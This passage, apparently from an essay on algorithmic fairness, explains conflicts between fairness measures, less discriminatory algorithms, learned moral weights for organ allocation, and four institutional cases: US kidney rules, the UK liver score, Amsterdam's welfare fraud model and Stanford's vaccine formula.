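share of honest people flagged = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of fraudsters found.

For the first group this gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40%, and for the second 0.25 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10%. Only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, differs. If precision and the share of fraudsters found are the same in both groups, honest people will face different risks of being flagged unless the base rates are equal, the algorithm never flags an honest person, or it finds no fraudsters. In 2016, Kleinberg, who also worked on the New York bail study, and two co-authors proved that a conflict of this general kind is unavoidable. Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar proof in 2017.

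The office could equalise the risk of honest people being wrongly flagged, but something else would have to change. To cut that risk to 10% in the first group without lowering precision, it could flag only 5 honest people there, but it would then catch only 7 or 8 of the 50 fraudsters instead of 30. Alternatively, it could flag another 24 honest people in the second group, which would raise their risk to the first group's 40% and leave nobody better off. With much better evidence about the first group, it might catch the same 30 fraudsters while flagging only 5 honest people. But flags would then no longer be equally reliable, since 86% would be correct in the first group and only 60% in the second.

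Which inequality is worse depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. If the office stops their payments while it investigates, honest claimants may be unable to pay their rent, and the gap between 40% and 10% is serious. If a flag brought extra nursing care, as in the health programme, failing to flag someone who needed it would be the worse mistake.

The office should also check the base rates before it accepts the conflict as real. It may have found more fraud in the first group because it investigated that group more. The 50% and 20% would then partly reflect how much it investigated each group, and the office would also have a target-variable problem.

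### Who may choose the measure

Calculation cannot settle which of these measures to use, since they all describe the same 200 people correctly. The developers can work out the consequences of using each measure, but this gives them no special right to decide who should bear the mistakes. A company that sells the software also has a reason to favour whichever measure makes its product look good.

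For a public benefit, officials who have legal authority over it and can lose an election or a court case over their choice have the best claim to choose. They should hear from both groups first and publish their reasons. A vote alone would not be enough, because if the first group is a small minority, most voters belong to the group that faces the 10% risk and may be content to leave things as they are. Laws against discrimination exist partly to protect people from such majorities, and they matter even more when the selector is a private employer or bank, where applicants have no vote.

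### When a fairer model costs nothing

Under American discrimination law, a firm can be liable for a policy with unequal effects, even unintended ones, if it could have met its needs with less inequality. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains how such a case proceeds. For example, a rejected loan applicant might show that a bank approves fewer women than men. The bank might reply that it needs its credit model to predict who will repay. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the bank equally well with a smaller gap in approvals.

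Many models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes, although people often assume that machine learning finds the one best model. For example, one model might approve 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 55 and 45, with the same total number of errors. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude that when a model has unequal effects, an equally good and less discriminatory one almost always exists. They want the law to require a firm that defends an unequal model in court to show that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one before using it. They also want new regulations to make finding and adopting such alternatives a standard part of building a model.

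Proving that one model is better than another is difficult. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves every new applicant but, among people in the bank's old records, only those who repaid their loans. The rule makes no mistakes on the old records and produces no gap between groups among new applicants, yet no bank could use it. Ordinary models can also fit old data too closely, in less obvious ways. Laufer and colleagues therefore say that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to judge what is reasonable, for instance by being more suspicious of an alternative much more complicated than the original.

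A bank may still argue that unequal base rates make an unequal model unavoidable. To test this, take the same two groups of 100, but suppose that 50 people in the first and 20 in the second would repay a loan. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves, minus the share of bad borrowers it approves multiplied by a weight for how costly such mistakes are (here 1). A perfect model would score 1 and approve 50 people in one group and 20 in the other. To close that gap with the least loss of usefulness, the bank would also approve 30 people in the second group who won't repay. With 130 bad borrowers in all, the score would fall by 30/130, to about 0.77.

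Any model that scores below 0.77 could therefore, in principle, give way to one that is equally useful and has no gap. A model with the same success rates as the welfare algorithm would approve 42 of the 70 good borrowers and 28 of the 130 bad ones, for a score of only 0.38. This doesn't give the bank a better model, because the calculation assumes that somebody already knows who will repay. It does refute the claim that arithmetic alone forces an unequal model on the bank. (Approving equal shares may still be a poor kind of fairness. A loan that someone can't repay does them no favours.)

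Finding the best alternative can take an impractical amount of computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But they show that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the best. If the law ignored tiny improvements, firms couldn't use the difficulty of the search as an excuse.

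They also tried a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained a model many times with small random changes, picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. On data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, the average gap fell by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. The most accurate type of model also became slightly more useful, while the simplest became less so. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was small to begin with, the search did not significantly reduce it. A firm can therefore sometimes narrow the gap without making its model less useful, but it has to search for such a model and may not find one.

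Even a careful search often led to rejecting the model that later turned out to have the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues infer that it may be unwise to punish a firm merely for testing and rejecting a less discriminatory model, since a firm searching in good faith could do the same.

These comparisons still need a fairness measure. The search above compared the share of each group that a model selected, which is a different measure from the risk to honest people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter test. It counts an alternative as less discriminatory only if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair between them, and better in at least one of these respects. It treats the existence of such an alternative as a statistical hypothesis, because a regulator has limited data and an apparent improvement may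 be due to chance. Few people could object to replacing a model with one that passes this test. But in many pairs of algorithms, one will be more accurate for the first group and the other for the second, and the test won't rank these.

### Putting moral weights into the formula

We also can't use a fairness measure to decide how much Ben's six-year wait should count against Ada's extra years. The most direct way to decide is for a committee to write down weights, as OPTN's lung committee did. Everyone can then see the weights and argue about them. But the committee has to put a number on something its members may only have a vague feeling about, and general moral principles such as justice are little help in choosing whether to give a long wait 15% or 25% of the points.

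Researchers have therefore tried to work out the weights from people's judgments about particular cases. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used judgments from members of the public to estimate weights for an algorithm that matches patients and donors in kidney exchanges.

The researchers first asked 100 people to name four facts about patients that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though they had used it as an example in the question. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Having dependents was well behind (18 to 5). The researchers kept only the top three.

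They gave each of the three facts two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A second group of 289 people chose which patient in every pair should get a single kidney. They picked the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%.

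The researchers turned these 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rate players from their match results. If two patients have scores a and b, the estimated chance that someone prefers the first is a ÷ (a + b). The healthy young light drinker scored 1 and a similar patient with cancer scored 0.236, so the estimated chance that someone prefers the healthy one is 1 ÷ 1.236, or about 81%. The old heavy drinker with cancer scored less than 0.003.

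Finally, they used the scores in the exchange algorithm, only to break ties. When several plans achieved the largest possible number of transplants, the algorithm chose the one whose patients had the highest total score. In simulations covering five years, the new algorithm and an ordinary one each found a match for about 62% of patients. The ordinary algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all of the change affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

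A high score shows how widely people agree on a preference. A patient with a score of 1 is not four times as important as one with 0.236, because everyone might agree that one patient's claim is only slightly stronger than another's. Freedman and colleagues tested whether the sizes of the scores mattered by replacing them with almost equal ones in the same order, such as 1, 0.999 and 0.998. The matches hardly changed, because the scores only broke ties. It would be a mistake to put these scores into the hospital's points formula, where one consideration can outweigh another and the size of each weight determines who gets the kidney.

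The researchers don't recommend using their results in a real exchange. They recruited participants through Amazon's online job marketplace, and say a real project should also involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. They admit the right mix of these groups isn't obvious. A surgeon knows more than most people about skin cancer, but medical training doesn't seem to help much with judging whether a patient's small children should count.

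### Learning from ethicists

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) instead used training data from ethicists to build METHAD, a system that advises whether to give an individual patient a treatment. They rejected public surveys because hospital cases contain too much detail for a survey, and court rulings because what is legal isn't always ethical.

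METHAD is based on the principles that the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medicine. A user answers up to 20 questions, such as how much the treatment would extend the patient's life, what harm it might do and whether the patient can consent. A small network combines the answers. Each of its points stands for something people can name, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and passes its value to other points through weighted links. The result is a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

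The system learned the weights from 69 cases, mostly found in textbooks. Many came with a recommended answer. For the rest, the team's ethicists decided what a hospital ethics committee would probably say. The computer started with random sets of weights, kept those that came closest to the ethicists' answers, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. The researchers trained the system on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

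The worst mistakes concerned patients who were fully able to decide and refused a treatment that would help them greatly. A standard example is the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. METHAD favoured treating such patients against their will far more than the ethicists did. Many of its training cases paired a large benefit and small side effects with a recommendation to treat, and it hadn't learned that a refusal can outweigh them. The researchers reduced the problem by adding more examples in which the patient's wishes were decisive. They could do this only because they already knew the right answer, so a similar mistake might go unnoticed on a question where ethicists were less certain.

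The *American Journal of Bioethics* published replies from other researchers, including Barwise and Pickering's *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist*. The most basic objection is that an algorithm can agree with ethicists and still be wrong. The 75% agreement is also hard to judge, because the study doesn't report how often two ethics committees would agree with each other. Meier and colleagues accept that committee decisions aren't objectively correct, and don't expect anyone to use METHAD without supervision in the near future.

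METHAD would also not help with Ada and Ben, because high-stakes selection is mostly about justice, the principle that covers the sharing of scarce resources. METHAD's designers left that principle out because countries and philosophers disagree so much about what it requires.

### Predicting better judgments

Both projects copy the judgments people make, including careless ones. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, hope to correct for these. They describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, couldn't review the charts and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. An AI system could predict what he would have chosen if he had been informed, clear-headed and impartial. If its prediction differed from his first choice, he would have a reason to stop and think.

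Their method starts by asking the public and doctors which facts about patients should count and which should not. Researchers tidy the answers, add facts that ethicists consider important, and check the list with new participants. They then create cases in which the facts conflict, and let participants decide each one or flip a coin. They use the answers to train a separate model of each person's judgments. Finally, to correct the models, researchers could give some participants more information or fewer facts to consider, measure how their answers change, and use the difference to predict what everyone would choose under better conditions.

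Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this a hybrid because it combines categories like those in moral principles with learning from cases. The term doesn't refer to people and machines sharing the work. They intend the resulting model to advise surgeons, but it would still be a hybrid in their sense if a hospital used it to replace a surgeon.

The correction step is attractive but hard to do neutrally. Almost everyone in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's early surveys agreed that race, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so removing the influence of those facts is fairly safe. Participants disagreed about whether a patient's children or criminal record should count. If someone gives great weight to children only when a case contains many other facts, they may be confused, or they may think that children matter more in that context. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge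 that these two explanations can be hard to tell apart. A researcher who treats the answer as confusion and removes it may replace the participant's values with the researcher's own.

Later experiments, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer helped conduct, found another problem with the human judgments these algorithms are built on. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about who should get a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. For controversial pairs of patients, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. This is a smaller problem for a method like Freedman's, because passing moods can largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people. It is a bigger problem for a model of one surgeon, which might learn a view he held only briefly.

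Averaging won't help if the model misrepresents how people decide. Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they made such choices. Participants weighed the same facts differently and used different shortcuts, and some changed their minds or lacked confidence in their answers. A formula that adds up weighted points misrepresents someone who, for example, looks at age only when two patients are equally sick. It also gives an answer even when the person would have said they didn't know. If learned weights are to guide real decisions, people should at least see what the weights imply for some actual pairs of patients and be able to reject the weights.

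### The same algorithm everywhere

An algorithm that is acceptable in one company may do much more harm if every company uses it. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a good candidate is rejected by all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same algorithm, it makes the same mistake each time, and 100 out of every 1,000 good candidates can't get a job with any of them. The average error rate is the same in both cases. (Independence is an exaggeration, because human employers often share prejudices, but they rarely agree as exactly as copies of one program.)

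Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason doesn't necessarily wrong them. In their view, the moral problem arises when the same arbitrary reason shuts a person out of a large part of the job market. If they are right, nobody can rank algorithms ethically just by inspecting them, because the harm also depends on who else uses them. An ethicist who helps a supplier build the best hiring algorithm on the market could make this problem worse, since more employers would buy it.

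Using several different algorithms would help if they didn't all learn from the same data. Randomness could help too. Jain, Creel and Wilson argued in 2024 that institutions using machine learning to allocate scarce resources should include some randomness, because people who narrowly miss out also have a claim and the scores are uncertain. People with stronger claims would get better odds. If the ten employers still shared an algorithm but each held its own lottery among candidates with similar scores, a good candidate whom the algorithm slightly underrates might have a 30% chance with each employer, and so about a 97% chance of at least one offer. With a strict cutoff, all ten might reject the same candidate.

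Ada and Ben face a single draw for one kidney, so the argument from repeated chances doesn't apply to them, but the argument from uncertainty does. Ben's narrow win under the first set of weights depended on a forecast that Ada would gain 14 years, not 17. If the doctors can't tell 14 from 17, Ben's higher score is little evidence that his claim is stronger, and a lottery would better reflect that uncertainty. A lottery is harder to justify when the gap between the scores is wider. Drawing lots between patients with 90 points and 20 would often give the kidney to someone with a much weaker claim.

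A lottery also doesn't help people whom the algorithm scores too low to enter it. In the health programme, drawing lots among patients near the cutoff would have helped a few of the Black patients just below it. The others needed an algorithm that predicted illness instead of cost.

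## What happened when institutions tried to build a fair algorithm?

The researchers who found that the American health programme was predicting cost instead of illness could test a better target on old records, where a mistake hurt nobody. But an institution has to choose a rule while patients and lawyers argue about it, and people then gain or lose by the result. Reporters and researchers have closely followed four attempts to build a fair algorithm: the American rules for allocating kidneys, the British score for offering livers, a model for checking welfare applications in Amsterdam, and a formula for sharing out the first COVID-19 vaccines at Stanford.

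### Kidneys in the United States

American hospitals were ranking kidney patients by formula long before 2014, so the new rules replaced an older algorithm rather than decisions by a committee. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit, ran the national system. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) summarises a talk by David Robinson, who studied the redesign and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee behind it. The old formula sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient, who might die while the kidney could still have worked for years. It also gave old donors' kidneys to young patients, who often needed another transplant later.

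UNOS started rewriting the formula in 2003 and held several public debates. Early drafts focused on the years of life a patient would gain from a transplant. A 2008 proposal to maximise those years would have always put younger patients first, so Ada would have ranked above Ben however long he had waited. Among those who objected was a patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that slowly destroys the kidneys. Healthy habits had made this patient's kidneys last longer, but the proposal would have ranked them lower because they were older when their kidneys failed.

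The next plan, the 20/80 proposal, would have given the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest to the fifth of patients likely to live longest, and the other four fifths to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Older patients would have done better than under the 2008 plan. But the government argued that the proposal broke the Age Discrimination Act, because a programme that received federal money would be using age so openly to make decisions.

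The rules that took effect in late 2014 kept the first half of that plan and dropped the second. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the adults with the longest expected survival, according to a score based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Waiting time largely determines who gets the other kidneys. (In Stanford HAI's summary, by contrast, waiting time decides who gets the youngest fifth of kidneys, and age-matching applies only to the oldest fifth.) Age still counts, but as one of four factors in the survival score. Under these rules, the hospital's answer could depend on the kidney, with Ada ahead for an excellent one and Ben for an ordinary one.

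The new rules also counted a patient's wait from the start of dialysis, even if they joined the list much later, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them. Allan Massie and colleagues compared transplants shortly before and after the change, and reported in 2016 that rates had risen for younger adults and for Black and Hispanic patients and fallen for older people. More of the transplanted kidneys were also slow to start working. Some of the early gains probably came from clearing a backlog, since many patients were credited with years of extra waiting time on the same day.

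All this public debate overlooked a large problem. According to Robinson, people argued about equity between patients while few paid attention to the borders of the areas within which hospitals shared organs. Waits could be 20 times as long in one area as in another, and wealthy patients could join several lists. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the same kind of border. A lung donated just across the state line in New Jersey would have gone to someone there, even if that person was less ill. UNOS then replaced the fixed areas with a circle around each donor hospital. (Surgeons and organ agencies can still bypass the kidney ranking, so the written rule doesn't fully determine who gets a kidney.)

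The long debate also had a drawback. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a far worse formula stayed in use for about ten years while people discussed its replacement.

### Livers in Britain

Until 2018, British regions gave the sickest patients priority for livers, using a fairly simple formula based on blood tests. The National Health Service (NHS) then moved to one national list and the Transplant Benefit Score. For each available liver, the score estimates how long every patient on the list would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

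Surprisingly, this works against the young, because the score counts only the next five years. Two invented patients illustrate the effect.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with the liver | 40 | 14 |
| Years of life without it | 6 | 3 |
| Lifetime gain | 34 | 11 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with the liver | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without it | 3.5 | 2.0 |
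| Gain that the score counts | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The younger patient's body copes better with a failing liver for a while, so they would survive more of the next five years without a transplant. Most of the extra years a transplant would give them come after year five, and the score doesn't count those. Almost everyone who gets a liver can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years, so the first half of the calculation differs little between patients. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant, although its supporters had presented its forecast of survival after a transplant as the main reason to adopt it.

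The designers appear to have chosen five years because they had good data for that period and not for longer ones. A patient group warned them through official channels in 2015, well before the launch, that the cap would undervalue young adults' lives, but the warning changed nothing. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the NHS told her repeatedly that she wouldn't understand it. She found that no doctor could override it and that there was no appeal. She eventually worked out how it scored people like her by trying numbers in a web app that a surgeon's research team had built. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In 2024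 a study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

The score had another, less obvious fault. It predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. The designers had built a separate model for each group from separate records, and the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model looked reasonable on its own, and the error showed only when someone ran both on the same imaginary patients. A 2022 revision corrected it but kept the five-year cap, which was still in place when Narayanan and colleagues wrote in 2024.

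The score has a serious defence. Follow-up studies found that the new scheme saved more lives than the old one, and some of the score's critics want to replace it with MELD, which also has problems with cancer patients. A reader's comment below the essay relays a reply by Raj and colleagues, who stress that deaths on the waiting list fell. They also say that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. But the NHS changed from regional lists to a national one at the same time, so the score may not have caused the fall in deaths, and a scheme can save more lives overall while treating the young unfairly. Although Narayanan and colleagues had all argued against predictive optimization in general, in this essay they accept that some principled rule is necessary and that this one may be worth keeping if the NHS repairs it.

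They suggest collecting data over longer periods, adjusting the score so that recipients' ages match what society thinks right, or, less attractively, removing age from the calculation. Counting lifetime gain in full would satisfy the patient group of 2015, but it would also bring back something close to the American proposal of 2008, which failed because it favoured the young too much. Some cap on the years counted might therefore be defensible as a way to limit how far long futures outweigh short ones, but nobody seems to have chosen five years for that reason.

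### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at their home. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by three news organisations. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first reading. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One document predicted savings of €2.4 million a year.

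Amsterdam's officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly through an algorithm for childcare benefits, and the whole government resigned over it in 2021. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. A high score led to further scrutiny, never directly to a refusal. The city described the pilot in the public register of government algorithms.

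The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. Its criticism led the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on. Elected city councillors heard of the project only in the month set for the pilot.

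To test the model, officials ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
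| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures but harder on the Dutch by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. This is a real example of the conflict between fairness measures described earlier. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread needless investigations evenly. The gap was worse for applicants with a non-Western nationality, who were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged.

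The likely source was bias in the training data, which came from 3,400 earlier investigations by city staff. The designers therefore gave more weight to past applications from people with a Western nationality that had deserved investigation and to blameless ones from people with a non-Western nationality, and less weight to the rest. The gap almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But blameless full-time parents, whom the model had already flagged more often than other blameless applicants, fared relatively worse than before.

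Amsterdam also checked its caseworkers for the same bias, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern.

The city ran a live pilot in 2023 with nearly 1,600 applications. The corrected model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. It flagged too many people because its cutoff was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The cutoff would have been easy to raise, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

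Some of that reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been more conclusive, but a pilot of this size can't distinguish small biases from chance, especially when the city compares several groups.

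The two reports disagree about how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than people comes from comparing different applications from different periods.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023 and later said he could hardly have justified a pilot with enormous bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice, because the city's own analysis had found them biased. Anke van der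 Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that they were biased and said her group had always said so. She and other advocates thought the city should instead have addressed low benefits and its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### Vaccines at Stanford

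Stanford Medicine, a hospital and medical school in California, expected 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, too few for its staff. The vaccine was new, so the hospital had no earlier practice to replace. It wrote a formula that gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) lists age, COVID-19 prevalence and state health guidelines among the factors. Three factors concerned the person's job or department: how common the disease was there, how many tests came back positive, and what share of the hospital's tests came from people in that role. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) notes that the first two look oddly similar.

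Stanford's hospital has more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training, many of whom were treating COVID-19 patients every day. Only seven of them were on the list for the first 5,000 vaccines. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that places went instead to higher-ranking doctors who were less likely to catch the virus from patients.

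Residents lost points in two ways. The formula gave points to people over 65 or under 25, and most doctors in training fall between those ages. They also rotate between units, so the records gave them no fixed location. Residents told Palo Alto Online that they therefore received zero points for location (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020). The problem with location seems to have been an accident, but the emphasis on age followed from the formula's goal. Experts explain in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) that a hospital trying to prevent deaths among its staff will favour older people, while one trying to prevent infections will favour whoever meets the most patients. Stanford's formula leaned towards preventing deaths. It also didn't account for the many older doctors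 who had stopped meeting patients and so were much less likely to catch the disease at work.

OneZero's opinion article *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* says that the hospital allegedly asked ethicists and infectious disease experts for advice. Their advice, if they gave any, is not known. A resident told The Stanford Daily that no residents, senior doctors, programme directors or department chairs had taken part. A resident might have noticed the missing location within minutes, without any expertise in ethics.

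Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, explained that the formula ranked most residents high enough to get one of the first 10,000 doses, but that the leaders hadn't realised almost none would get one of the first 5,000. A trial run with the right number of doses would have shown them this. The chief residents wrote that leaders knew of the error on Tuesday, three days before the first injections, and went ahead anyway. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, said instead that lists meant for review went out as final and that staff began correcting them on Thursday.

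On Friday residents protested outside the hospital, and one leader told them that the algorithm clearly hadn't worked. Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) quotes a neurology resident's emailed reply that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times. She was right. The algorithm was a set of hand-written rules and used no machine learning. The hospital's leaders apologised the same day and took full responsibility. For a few hours the doses went to whoever stood in line. Stanford then dropped the formula and asked department heads who was at most risk, and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

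At other hospitals near Stanford, people had decided who would be vaccinated first. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* describes how doctors, administrators and ethics experts at UCSF, a university hospital in San Francisco, put everyone who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms into one priority group, including the cleaners. At least one surgeon got her appointment by lottery. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated. UCSF's fixed rule was also an algorithm in the broad sense, but it did better than Stanford's because it was simple and based on exposure. In *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness*, Karen Hao, who reported on Stanford's formula for MIT Technology Review, says that many hospitals ranked staff by department alone.

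An expert committee can get such a rule wrong too. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argue in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* that the national committee advising on vaccines violated its own ethical principles, for instance by prioritizing health care workers too broadly and implicitly endorsing first come, first served.

### Finding the faults and repairing them

| | Could people see the fault in the written rule? | Repair | Was the earlier practice measured the same way? |
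|---|---|---|---|
| US kidneys | Yes, while it was still a proposal, except for the borders | Two plans dropped, borders redrawn later | The earlier practice was also a formula |
| UK livers | Yes for the five-year cap, hardly for cancer | Cancer in 2022, the cap not by 2024 | For deaths |
| Amsterdam welfare | No, only in the results | Tried once, then abandoned | Yes, before the pilot |
| Stanford vaccines | Yes, but staff saw it too late | Replaced within days | There was none |

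An explicit rule helped most when the algorithm's goal was at fault. Anyone who read that the liver score counted five years could work out what would happen to the young, and a patient group did. The kidney proposals were public, so patients could calculate their own place under them. Reading the rule helped much less for the cancer patients in Britain or in Amsterdam, where the model was easy to interpret but the 15 facts it used looked harmless. In those cases, somebody had to run the system and count who lost out.

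Noticing a fault was not enough to get it fixed. The British patient group was right about the problem eight years before newspapers reported it. Stanford's residents won in a day, but they were doctors who worked in the building, and the hospital could not function without them. A welfare applicant in Amsterdam or a 31-year-old waiting for a liver has nothing like that power. The American kidney patients had the law on their side, at least on age.

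We can't tell from four chosen cases how often such projects succeed. Three of them became famous because something went wrong, and journalists have little to write about when a formula works. The counts of cancelled systems have the same weakness. Amsterdam probably also looks unusually conscientious because it handed over its files at once, while Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for such material elsewhere. None of the four used a large opaque model, so we can learn little from them about a system whose designers can't follow its reasoning. The cases also can't show that openness leads to repair, because the institutions differed in so many other ways.

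The four cases also contain very little evidence about unaided human judgment. Only Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for the bias it feared in its model, and it found some. The city stopped using the model because it was biased, then returned the work to the caseworkers, who were biased in the same direction, without correcting their bias. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by 2025 had postponed it several times.

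## Which steps should people keep?

When Amsterdam ended its pilot, it gave the whole first reading of welfare applications back to its caseworkers. It could instead have divided the work, for instance by letting caseworkers read the applications and using a model only to check whether they flagged one group too often. The phrase "human in the loop" covers nearly all of the many forms a hybrid procedure can take. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that lawmakers often require a person without saying what that person should do. They call one common mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator adds a person because algorithms handle unusual cases badly, and expects to get the strengths of both. But working with an algorithm changes the person's job, and may leave them with tasks that people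 do badly, such as staying alert for hours while nothing goes wrong.

### Six points of entry

A hospital that uses the points formula for Ada and Ben could bring people in at six points.

| Where a person enters | What they can know | What they can correct | Which objection they help to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the weights | The aims, and who would gain under each set of weights | A goal that leaves out something important | A machine cannot judge morally |
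| Approving the model | How it performs on old records and invented patients | A poor target, a bad cutoff, unequal errors between groups | Nobody answers for mistakes |
| Handling exceptions | Unusual facts that a doctor or patient reports | A score that misses those facts | The decision treats Ben as a statistic |
| Taking the final decision | Both files, and perhaps both patients | Wrong data, or a ranking nobody could defend in this case | Nobody bears the moral weight |
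| Auditing samples | Patterns across many past decisions | Faults that recur | Nobody answers for mistakes |
| Hearing appeals | What the losing patient thinks went wrong | Errors that only the patient noticed | Ben gets no adequate explanation |

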